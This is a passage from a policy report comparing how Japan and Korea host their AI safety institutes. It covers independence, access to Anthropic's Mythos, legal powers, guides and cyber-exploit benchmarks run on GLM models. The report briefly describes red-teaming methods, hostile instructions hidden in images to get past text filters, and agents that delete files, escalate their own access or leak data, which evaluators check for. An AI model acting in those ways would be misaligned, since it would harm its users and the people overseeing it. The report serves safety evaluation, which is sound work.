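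ETRI could reduce the conflict of interest while keeping K-AISI. The usual remedy is recusal, in which people with an interest in a case leave it to others. The AI Basic Act has an article on recusal for members of the National AI Strategy Committee, according to the contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT, but no article heading mentions recusal for the safety institute. A rule could require K-AISI to hand any product containing ETRI's technology to an outside evaluator and to publish the result.

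Kim's proposal to use private evaluators would make such a rule easier to follow. Kim does not think K-AISI can do every safety evaluation itself, and wants specialised private firms to take on particular fields while the institute helps them develop. These firms could test ETRI's technology without answering to ETRI's president. But they would have a different conflict of interest, because firms paid by developers have a reason to keep them happy.

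### No known case of a suppressed finding

There appears to be no documented case of a ministry or host agency delaying, softening or withholding a finding by either institute. Lee Jeong-heon cites none, J-AISI's annual report describes no interference with results, and Kim did not complain of any in the November interview.

This is only mildly reassuring. In April 2026 J-AISI could not yet carry out its own evaluations, so it had few findings anyone would want to hide. K-AISI does test models, but much of its information can reach companies without becoming public. For example, it shares what the 80 volunteers report with the companies concerned. Its planned safety portal, due in early 2027 at the earliest, will give people information or refer them to the responsible agency. Private warnings are often the fastest way to get a product fixed, but they also mean that a superior may never need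 to suppress a finding, because nobody outside would expect to see it.

Both institutes can at least complain about their own situation. J-AISI publishes criticism of how its ministries organise it, and Kim tells reporters that wanting to test companies' models does not get the Korean institute invited to do so. Kim also said the institute had asked the government for a shared testing facility cut off from outside networks. Asking for more resources is fairly safe for the head of a public body and usually suits the host agency too, so naming a Korean or Japanese company's dangerous model would be a much better test of independence.

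### Lee Jeong-heon's proposal for K-AISI

Lee called for an amendment to the AI Basic Act that would provide legal independence, a separate budget and control over appointments. 김's article of 28 September 2026 reported these demands but did not mention a bill, and it is unconfirmed whether Lee has filed one since.

Other legislators had already filed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Seven had gone to the science and communications committee, on which Lee sits, and two were still open for public comment. None of the eight that 안 describes concerns K-AISI's independence. They deal with matters such as AI agents, training data, labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI to manage workers.

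One of them could still make Lee's proposal more important. Kim Sung-won, a People Power Party legislator, wants to let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Someone would have to judge which models qualify, and K-AISI's six evaluators are among the few public employees in Korea who test for such dangers. If their results could put a company under state supervision, the company would have good reason to ask whether the evaluators answered to a ministry that supports its rivals.

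김's report includes no reply to Lee from MSIT or ETRI. Kim, the institute's director, comments there, but not on independence. In the November interview, Kim asked for the isolated facility, more specialists and permission to test models before release, but did not ask for the institute to leave ETRI. Kim may be content with ETRI or may think it unwise to campaign against an employer in the press. Lee does not yet have Kim's public support.

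On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a general rule that the government should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before writing a new AI law. The committee wanted to bring some order to AI legislation, as legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, roughly 4.7 times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly. The framework also calls for clearer rules for companies instead of additional duties, and for quick legislation when AI threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing laws are inadequate. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, gives the same account of the main principles. Neither 박 nor 김 mentions K-AISI when reporting the decision.

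The decision favours amending the AI Basic Act, as Lee proposes, over passing a separate law to found a new AI safety agency. It guides ministries, whose compliance the committee will check, but legislators remain free to propose what they like. Lee belongs to the governing Democratic Party, so MSIT's opinion probably matters more to the proposal's chances than the committee's rule does.

There is a recent precedent for creating a research body in this way. On 30 December 2025 the National Assembly passed the first amendment to the AI Basic Act, having merged nine bills into one. MLex (2025) reports that the amendment gave a new national AI research institute a legal basis. The Act now has two articles on setting up AI research institutes, one of them for bodies meant to secure AI technology for Korea. The Assembly was therefore willing to provide for a new institution to advance AI, but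 MLex does not list K-AISI's independence among the changes.

The AI Basic Act does not apply to defence and national security, and the committee wants the government to consider a separate law for them. Lee presents an independent K-AISI as part of a system for AI security, and the institute already counts national security risks among its subjects. If a separate law gives the most sensitive testing to another body, an amendment to the AI Basic Act could make K-AISI independent but leave it with less important work.

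### What a bill would have to settle

"Legal independence" could mean several arrangements. The Assembly could make K-AISI a corporation with its own board, which would remove ETRI from the chain of command. It could also keep ETRI as the parent but guarantee K-AISI its own budget and hiring, which attached institutes such as the National Security Research Institute already have. The second option would be cheaper and would meet two of Lee's three demands, but it would not remove the conflict of interest that comes from sharing a president with AI developers.

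Leaving ETRI would not free K-AISI from MSIT either. If the science minister appointed the new corporation's director and wrote its budget request, the institute would still answer to someone whom a bad report on a government-backed model would embarrass. K-AISI might even be more exposed, because the ETRI president would no longer stand between the director and the minister. A bill would do more for independence if it gave the director a fixed term, allowed dismissal only for stated reasons and let someone other than the science minister make the appointment.

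The proposal, as 김 reports it, also does not cover publication. K-AISI could control its own money and appointments and still need MSIT's permission to release a finding. Requiring K-AISI to publish evaluations within a set time, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, would address the fear of softened reports more directly. The Assembly could add this requirement to Article 12 whether or not K-AISI stays in ETRI.

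### Japan's plan to bring J-AISI closer to the Cabinet Office

The nearest Japanese equivalent is the Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee's December 2025 proposal to leave J-AISI in IPA but have the Cabinet Office share in supervising it.

IPA has since made its hiring more flexible, but joint supervision would require a change in the law. J-AISI has no equivalent of Korea's Article 12 that legislators could amend. The AI Promotion Act has chapters on general principles, basic measures, the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters, but none on a safety institute. Joint supervision would fit more naturally in the law that governs IPA, where it would affect METI's authority over its own agency.

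The Japanese plan would probably make J-AISI stronger without making it much more independent. Joint supervision would weaken METI's control over the institute and bring J-AISI closer to the prime minister, who can make other ministries cooperate. It would also give the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's efforts to spread AI, more say over what J-AISI studies. J-AISI might find it easier to publish a finding that embarrassed one Japanese company, because METI could no longer object alone, but harder to publish one that cast doubt on the government's whole AI strategy.

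## Access to models and legal powers: what neither host agency can supply

Neither IPA nor ETRI can require an AI company to show the institutes a model before releasing it, and moving J-AISI closer to the prime minister or taking K-AISI out of ETRI would not change that. Developers choose whom to give access to their models, and parliaments decide whether developers may refuse. In 2026 the American government also began to decide which foreigners could use the most capable American models.

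Both countries faced this problem with Claude Mythos, a series of models from the American company Anthropic. The models are so good at hacking that Anthropic released them only to approved organisations. Many of these belong to Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and public bodies use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals can exploit them. Japan and Korea therefore had to prepare for attacks by models of this kind, but their safety institutes could not simply buy an account to test one.

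### Testing before release and testing a public model

An evaluator can test a public model with little help from its developer by opening an account, sending the model thousands of questions and scoring the answers. This works well for judging what ordinary users will encounter, such as bad medical advice in Korean. It works less well for dangerous abilities, because the developer's safeguards stay on. When the model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is unable to write one or has only been trained to refuse. The developer may also close an account that keeps asking for attack programs. By the time the evaluator finds a dangerous ability, the public already has access to it.

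To let evaluators test a model before release, the developer has to give them access to it. The developer may also supply a version that rarely refuses requests, so that they can measure the model's full ability. It may explain how the safeguards work, which helps the evaluators attack them efficiently. The evaluators usually have days or weeks, and they promise to keep what they learn confidential. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still fix, restrict or delay the model.

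Mythos was in use for months but closed to most evaluators, who needed Anthropic's permission to test it even after its release. Evaluators do not need the developer's permission to test open-weight models.

Kim Myuhng-joo, K-AISI's director, named model access as one of the institute's unsolved problems in the November 2026 interview with 김. Kim said companies do not volunteer for evaluation, so K-AISI has to get better at testing and secure access through diplomacy and *jedo* (laws and official procedures). Better testing can help with access, because a developer has more reason to invite an evaluator who might find something its own staff missed. But even an excellent evaluator needs another means of access when the developer is not interested.

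Kim also wants a procedure for accidents. If an AI agent causes damage, investigators need its log, which records its instructions and actions, to establish whether the user or the model was at fault. Kim proposed that Korea receive this information and be able to investigate when an accident abroad harms Korean users. That would help K-AISI learn from failures, though a foreign company would again hold the evidence.

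K-AISI neither permits nor stops releases, so its findings have an effect only if a company or the government acts on them. Britain's institute has the same limit. This limit matters less when the developer has invited the test, since a company that asks for an opinion before release will probably listen to it.

### What Korea can require of developers

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act puts safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold set in the enforcement decree. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. If the minister suspects a violation, officials can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to stop or correct what it is doing. The fine for ignoring such an order is at most 30 million won, a very small sum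 for a frontier developer. MSIT also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

These duties give the ministry reports about a model but do not give K-AISI access to the model itself. A developer can assess its own risks and send in the results without involving a Korean evaluator. The Act makes supporting this safety work one of the institute's tasks, so K-AISI can help companies comply and advise MSIT on whether a report is convincing, but the minister receives the report and issues any order. The Act does not require approval before release, so the minister can intervene only if there is a violation.

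The Act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used for decisions such as hiring, lending or medical care. This category depends on how a system is used. It fits Mythos badly, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous whatever its buyer intends.

Kim Sung-won's bill on state designation of dangerous models is aimed at this gap. According to 안, the bill's rationale is that the current law has only general rules for high-impact AI and lacks a proper system for managing high-risk models and their cyber threats. Two bills from the governing Democratic Party deal with how people use AI. Kim Hyun's would require companies to limit an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to review security before using AI and control what it can access.

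None of the three bills, as 안 describes them, would give K-AISI the right to test models before release. Kim Sung-won's bill comes closest, because the state would need test results to decide which models to designate. Adding a clause that requires developers to supply their models for that testing would improve K-AISI's access more than separating it from ETRI would.

Such a clause would still have limits. The AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea. But a developer that does not offer a model in Korea faces little risk under Korean law. Anthropic could have withheld Mythos from all Korean customers, and Korean companies would still have been exposed to attackers who used it or a similar model.

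### What Japan can require, and what it plans to add

Japan's AI Promotion Act gives the state weaker powers. The government can investigate AI services and offer their providers guidance, and companies have a general duty to cooperate with its policies, but the Act contains no penalties. The Act does not mention a safety institute, so it gives J-AISI none of these powers. The Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee suggested that developers commission tests from J-AISI, but this would also be voluntary, and a developer could release its model without a test.

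The Japanese government has used requests for other purposes too. In August 2026 it issued guiding principles urging domestic AI companies and overseas ones operating in Japan to disclose their models' training data, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026).

The Japanese government revised its AI policy sooner than it might otherwise have because of Mythos. In June 2026, about six months after adopting the AI Basic Plan, it published a draft revision that highlighted the growing risk of cyber attacks using AI. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government had models such as Mythos in mind and wanted to work more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers. This resembles the diplomacy that Kim wants for Korea. But the plan directs Japanese ministries and cannot make a company in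 San Francisco cooperate with them.

On 27 November the Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyber attacks. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, interprets this duty as aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government hopes to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, but for now its powers are unchanged.

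Whether the bill helps J-AISI depends on its details. A duty to prevent cyber attacks could require a company to block suspicious users and keep records, which officials could check without testing the model. Penalties for refusing an investigation would be more useful, because they could let the state compel answers to questions it can already ask. Jiji's account mentions neither a compulsory test before release nor any role for J-AISI. But someone will have to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and the government already plans for J-AISI to test frontier models. The bill could give the institute that job while leaving it inside IPA.

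### How Korea gained Mythos and lost it

Korea's first contacts with Anthropic over safety were at ministerial level. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, discussed cooperation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the AI summit in India in February 2026. On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. The Korean members reportedly included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) (최, 2026, *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"*). SK Telecom announced its early access to Mythos two days later (박, 2026, *SKT, 앤트로픽 '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류…미토스 접근 권한 획득*).

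KISA is a public agency under MSIT that deals with hacking and other threats to Korean networks. It was the only public body among the reported members, which did not include K-AISI. This made sense for Glasswing, which exists to repair software. But it meant that the Korean state's first route to Mythos was through an agency that would use the model for defence, rather than through K-AISI, whose job is to evaluate such models.

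The access lasted about ten days. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another of its top models. The order covered users abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Korean members had barely started using Mythos. 최 reports that two days after the order MSIT was still establishing the facts and was discussing a response in a group led by the presidential National Security Office. MSIT also contacted Anthropic directly, according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"* (서, 2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding and promised to restore the service as soon as it could.

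The American government then restored access in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). *최첨단 AI에 깊어진 美 정부 개입…업계 우려 확산* (강, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at about the same time to offer its next model first to government-approved customers. By 1 July the American government had lifted the export control on Anthropic's models. *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나* (안, 2026) reports that the Korean government and the Korean members still knew only what Anthropic had announced publicly about Glasswing's restart. It is unclear when, or whether, they regained access to Mythos.

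This episode is hard to blame on ETRI. Samsung, one of the world's largest companies, lost access to Mythos on the same day as KISA, and a British or Japanese user would have lost it too. Even if K-AISI had been an independent corporation with a thousand staff, the order would still have excluded all its non-American employees.

The choice of ETRI as host may have mattered in a smaller way. If MSIT had put K-AISI inside KISA in 2024, the institute's evaluators would have been colleagues of the people with access to Mythos and might have learned something about the model from them. But a shared employer would not have changed the terms of access. Glasswing members received Mythos to protect their own systems, and Anthropic could have barred them from using it for a general safety evaluation.

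Many in Korea concluded that the country needed its own models. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports calls for Korea to develop a foundation model and to use its position in the chip industry as leverage. According to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] AI 보안 주권 확보 나선 'K-글래스윙'*, the Korean information security industry's association had proposed a "K-Glasswing" even before the ban. It would bring together security companies, AI companies and public bodies as part of the government's response to flaws found by AI. By September the government had a project, nicknamed "K-Mythos", to develop an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The association wanted to contribute the expertise of 340 security firms, according to 김 (2026), in *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야"*.

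A Korean model would be easier for K-AISI to test, since a ministry that pays for a model can make evaluation a condition of funding. K-AISI has already evaluated models from MSIT's foundation model programme. Such work would give its staff practice, but they would still not know what the strongest American models can do.

### Japan asks for information about software flaws

Japan's requests in the autumn of 2026 were also mostly about defence. In early November the government planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker into a system, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. A model like Mythos can find many of these flaws quickly, and whoever learns of one first has a chance to repair or exploit it.

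Early data would let Japan protect its systems without having the model. IPA could make good use of this data because it already handles reports of this kind. This is probably the clearest case in which J-AISI's host agency can help. However, J-AISI would need the model itself to learn how easily a criminal could get past its safeguards, or what it would do if it ran without supervision, because neither can be learned from a list of flaws in other companies' software.

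The request came amid a wave of cyber attacks. On 6 November the government announced an emergency package that included AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) puts the cost at $63 million and lists better threat intelligence, faster incident response and a team that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities. That team sounds much like the group of hackers that METI's minister had promised to set up at IPA.

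Google's offer went beyond data. Its cloud business will give Japanese government agencies, banks and operators of critical infrastructure early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a frontier model with stronger cybersecurity abilities, and to CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes this as part of a wider effort to strengthen the country's security. Government agencies may learn a good deal about the model by using it, but Google is offering it to them as customers who need protection, whereas an evaluator would want permission to misuse it.

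It is not publicly known which Japanese body, if any, asked Anthropic for access to Mythos itself, or whether J-AISI has tested it. Even with access, J-AISI could not have done much with the model in spring 2026, because it was not yet able to carry out its own evaluations.

### What the agreements with developers promise

MSIT signed an agreement with Anthropic on Korea's behalf on 18 June, six days after the American order and while that order was still in force. MSIT named K-AISI as Anthropic's partner on AI safety. The two are to work together on ways of checking safety, including evaluations of models and AI agents, according to *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (김, 2026). The agreement also covers how AI affects cyber attack and defence, the risks of misuse in Korean, red teaming of agents, and fast sharing of information about threats, including threats to banks.

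MSIT already had partnerships with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A day earlier it had announced that Korea was the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, as IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports. Within a few months the ministry had reached cooperation agreements with three of the leading American developers, which a small institute would have found hard to do alone.

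The agreements are weak in what they oblige the companies to do. The one with Anthropic is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that courts normally cannot enforce. It provides for K-AISI and Anthropic to work on evaluations, but 김's account of it mentions no right to test each new model before release. Five months later, Kim Myuhng-joo was still describing access as a problem to solve, which suggests that the June agreement had not settled it.

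MSIT also wanted more from the agreement than safety. Lee Do-kyu, the official who signed it, called the next two or three years decisive for the global AI market and hoped that working with Anthropic would drive innovation in Korea. Anthropic had opened its Seoul office the day before. A ministry that wants a company's investment may hesitate to insist on a test the company would find awkward, although the company also has a reason to please the ministry.

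J-AISI has had its own memorandum with Anthropic since October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo. Being part of IPA did not prevent the institute from dealing with a leading developer. Korea's agreement with Anthropic came eight months after Japan's.

Singapore's government made a similar agreement in October 2026, when its digital ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic that provides for technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Singapore's AI safety institute is based at a university, so three institutes with very different hosts have similar agreements.

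### Would a freestanding institute have obtained more?

The experience of other public bodies with Anthropic's models gives some idea of how much legal form matters.

| Body | Position | What it obtained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | Tested earlier Anthropic models before release, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 |
| EU cybersecurity agency | A separate agency of the EU | Mythos 5, after negotiations by Brussels |
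| KISA | A separate agency under MSIT | Reported Glasswing membership, interrupted after about ten days |
| K-AISI | Inside ETRI | A place in MSIT's agreement with Anthropic; access before release still unresolved in November |
| J-AISI | Inside IPA | A memorandum with Anthropic from 2025; no confirmed access to Mythos |

The EU's cybersecurity agency is the best example for supporters of independence. It has its own legal personality and was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But Brussels negotiated the access on its behalf. The EU is a huge market, and its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. An independent K-AISI would have had neither the market size nor the legal power. KISA is also a separate legal entity, and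 that did not protect its access in June.

Access to models can be uncertain even for the strongest evaluator, Britain's institute. It had tested Anthropic's models for years, but in September Anthropic reportedly left it out for the first time, from the tests of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Other reports said that the White House had restricted Britain's access. On 12 October the British AI minister confirmed that the country would keep its early access to new models, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. That a minister had to settle the matter publicly suggests that the institute's skill and reputation were no longer enough to secure access.

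A freestanding K-AISI with the same legal powers would therefore probably have obtained no more access to Mythos in June, and only a little more afterwards. It might have reassured developers about secrecy, since a company with an unreleased model could reasonably worry about who else at ETRI might learn about it. ETRI could address most of this worry with separate computers, restricted rooms and a rule that evaluators may not move straight to a competing project. Anthropic was willing to sign an agreement with MSIT despite the ministry's ties to Korean AI companies.

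Independence could even make access harder to get. K-AISI reached Anthropic through a ministry whose minister can meet Amodei at a summit and raise the issue of access with the American government. A separate institute would still need that help, and a ministry may work harder for its own project than for a body that has just left its control. J-AISI would gain more from the Cabinet Office's support in negotiations than from leaving IPA.

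A legal right to test would make a larger difference, at least for models that companies want to sell in Korea or Japan. But developers might respond by releasing their models there late or not at all, a serious risk for two governments that want their countries to use more AI. The right would also fail if the American government forbade a company to share the model. To test the most dangerous models, K-AISI and J-AISI would need an arrangement with the American government as well as the developer, perhaps through joint tests with the American institute, and only the Korean and Japanese governments can negotiate one.

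## Speed and results: how soon the institutes opened and what they have produced

An institute that cannot make developers hand over their models can still write guidance, build tools, test publicly available models and advise companies that ask for help. The governments' most practical argument for using existing agencies was that IPA and ETRI could get an institute running at once. How soon J-AISI and K-AISI started this work is a good check on that argument.

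### From announcement to first test

Both institutes probably opened sooner than new agencies could have, but Japan's opened much faster than Korea's. According to 春夏冬, Kishida announced J-AISI on 21 December 2023 at a meeting of the government's AI strategy council. It opened 55 days later, while K-AISI opened 190 days after it was announced.

| Step | J-AISI | K-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 21 December 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
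| Opening | 14 February 2024, after 55 days | 27 November 2024, after 190 days |
| First publication | 30 April 2024, 76 days after opening | No confirmed date |
| First guide | 18 September 2024, 217 days after opening | No confirmed date |
| First published results from a joint test with other institutes | 11 February 2025, 363 days after opening | 11 February 2025, 76 days after opening |
| First known model test of its own | Results on 2 October 2026, 961 days after opening | By 28 September 2026, within 670 days of opening |

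K-AISI may have first tested a model earlier than the last Korean date given here. Its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, has not said when the first test took place, but by late September 2026 the Korean press was describing such tests as regular work for the institute's evaluators.

Korea took more than three times as long as Japan to open its institute, even though MSIT chose ETRI to host it within a day of the president's speech. Korea spent the following months planning, whereas Japan opened J-AISI with only a provisional list of tasks.

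An institute can open before it is able to do much. J-AISI's first publication was the crosswalk that matches terms in American and Japanese guidelines, which a few well-informed people can write. Under its early timetable, J-AISI was to publish a second crosswalk, a guide to evaluation and a red-teaming procedure by August 2024. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, all three came out in the second half of September. A delay of a few weeks is not unusual for a new office.

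K-AISI had only eight people from ETRI when it opened. The last 2024 item in its news list, dated 24 December, is a comparison of Korean and American frameworks for trustworthy AI. It came from TTA, a Korean telecommunications standards and testing association, so it does not count as the institute's first publication.

Britain's institute was testing models within about six months of opening, but it grew out of a task force that already had staff. IPA and ETRI could give their institutes accountants and desks on the first day, but neither had a team with experience testing frontier models.

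K-AISI opened nine months after J-AISI but was testing models by itself at about the same time as J-AISI or earlier. K-AISI's founding plan included an evaluation division, whereas the Japanese government did not ask J-AISI to become an evaluator until late 2025. J-AISI's 961 days are a poor measure of how fast IPA works, since for most of that time nobody had told it to run such tests.

### Guides for companies

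J-AISI's best-known product is a manual for companies that develop AI systems or build them into other products. It first appeared in September 2024, in English as J-AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), and covers systems based on large language models. The guide takes six principles from Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, such as fairness and transparency, and turns them into ten "perspectives" from which a company should examine its system:

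- harmful output
- false information and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability, or whether people can check the grounds for an answer
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Each perspective in the guide has a goal, examples of risks and questions for the company to answer. The goal for robustness, for example, is that the system's answers stay stable when a user types garbled text or a hostile prompt. The managers responsible for the product normally carry out the evaluation and repeat it as the system changes. The guide also recommends using outside experts to make the result more objective.

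J-AISI has revised the guide twice to keep up with the technology. In March 2025 it added questions about systems that handle images. A sentence and an image can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, so a company should check whether its system detects such combinations. A filter that blocks hostile instructions in text may also fail when an attacker writes the same instructions inside an image.

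The revision of July 2026 deals with AI agents. According to J-AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), its staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and sorted them by the part of an agent they concern and by their effects. They added questions to eight of the original perspectives and wrote two new perspectives, on autonomous behaviour and on an agent's interactions with the outside world. Under the revised guide, a company should ask, for instance, whether it can observe and stop an agent that deletes files, gives itself more access or sends confidential data elsewhere.

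The guide is useful to a bank or hospital that wants to use a chatbot and does not know what could go wrong. It is less useful for judging frontier models. It covers effects on users and connected systems, but not on the rest of society. Companies also evaluate their own systems. The two revisions were 16 months apart, a long time in a field where, according to AISI Japan's annual report, new products replace old ones within months.

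The red-teaming guide explains how a company can attack its own system to see whether its protections hold. J-AISI published it on 25 September 2024 and added a worked example in March 2025, after trying the method on a prototype. The prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and bases its answers on them. The example starts with scenarios of what might go wrong, turns them into specific attacks, and ends with a report on the attacks and a final report of the conclusions. The trial was probably the institute's first hands-on test of an AI system, but its purpose was to improve the guide.

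### Tools and benchmarks

Companies without specialists find guides hard to use, because someone has to turn general questions into test data. In September 2025 J-AISI released free software that does part of this work. It contains test questions and a program that runs them on a company's system, and companies can change both. The software is apparently the automatic testing tool that NEC and other contractors built.

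About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to suggest improvements to the software, and roughly 100 people came to its public meeting in February 2026. More than 30 organisations belong to J-AISI's working group for trying out safety evaluations. These figures show that companies are interested, but not how many have run the software on a real product or fixed a fault because of it, which would be better evidence that the tool works.

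J-AISI also organises a project, now called JAI-Trust, to build a shared set of safety tests for AI in Japanese. It started in October 2025 and has groups on subjects such as bias, false information, information leaks and attempts to get around safeguards. A presentation on the project, published by AIST (2025), proposed making the training data public and keeping the test questions secret inside an evaluation platform. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on the answers and get good scores without making the models safer.

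According to the same presentation, companies and researchers take part as unpaid volunteers, while J-AISI handles the administration. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) funded the first year, with J-AISI due to take over from the financial year 2026. Nearly 500 people attended an event about the project in May 2026, according to 春夏冬. A small secretariat can therefore bring together far more experts than it could employ. But volunteers have other jobs, and J-AISI cannot order them to finish a test by the day a new model comes out.

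### J-AISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

On 2 October 2026 J-AISI published its own test of how well AI models could write programs that exploit software flaws. The test compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 out of 16 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI concluded that the ability to write advanced attack programs had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

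This conclusion was out of date when it appeared, because Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. J-AISI tested it with the same method and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the test in detail.

The evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In each task, the model writes an attack program and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the program and records which of five levels it reaches. At the highest level, the model can control which instruction V8 carries out next or make it run any code the attacker wants. J-AISI generally gave each model one attempt per task, with a limit of 300 exchanges.

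GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points in its first run, which was surprisingly low. The evaluators read the logs and found that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working attacks it had written in those tasks scored no points. They changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model, and ran both GLM models again.

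| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level | Tasks at the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

J-AISI deserves credit for publishing the failed run, because the run shows how easily a test can miss a dangerous ability. If the evaluators had accepted the first score, they would have told Japanese companies that the new model was weaker than the old one. They still do not know which of the three changes raised the score. The Opus 4.8 score also appears to come from the earlier test, so the gap between Opus and GLM-5.3 is best treated as approximate.

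Other organisations obtained similar results. Z.ai reported about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3, and the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported about 9.8, though CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task. J-AISI's evaluators could therefore run a difficult test and get a believable score, six months after the Cabinet Office had said that the institute could not run its own evaluations. In its timetable, the Cabinet Office had not expected evaluations until the financial year 2028, although it probably had a larger programme in mind.

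J-AISI estimated the fees for running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks at $679, and the tasks took about 74 hours of running time. Computing costs should therefore not stop an institute from doing this kind of evaluation, even if they limit other kinds.

J-AISI cautions that a successful attack in the test would not necessarily take over a real computer, because the evaluators ran V8 without the browser's other defences. It also notes that GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of these flaws during its training, and the evaluators did not test whether it could find new ones. On the other hand, a criminal can give an open-weight model better tools and unlimited attempts, so a low score would not prove that the model is safe.

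J-AISI is still slower than its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, while J-AISI took 108 days to publish its own. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, six weeks before J-AISI's. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. An American government report had therefore given reason for concern two weeks before J-AISI published its reassuring conclusion about GLM-5.2 on 2 October.

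CAISI's speed inside NIST suggests that a host agency need not slow an institute down. Inexperience is a more likely reason for J-AISI's delay. Approval by several ministries may have added to it, but there is no public record of when the evaluators finished their tests or how long they waited to publish.

### K-AISI's evaluations

K-AISI has tested a wider range of systems than J-AISI but published less about them. In the November 2026 interview, Kim said the institute's main achievement was the ability to examine AI before people use it. His examples were the safety evaluation for the government's foundation-model programme, assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI, and research with Singapore on AI agents.

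Kim gave no scores for any of them and did not describe the methods. He said the institute "took part" in the assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly, so other organisations may have done much of the work. Without results, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests were demanding or led Kakao or the National Assembly to change anything. Companies often prefer confidential advice, but a state programme and a parliament have less reason to withhold results.

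Independent evidence indicates that K-AISI tests models. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports on a visit to the institute, where staff demonstrated their platform for evaluating model safety. They use it to look for dangerous abilities in the latest Korean and foreign models, including abilities relevant to cybersecurity, national security and the unsupervised behaviour of agents.

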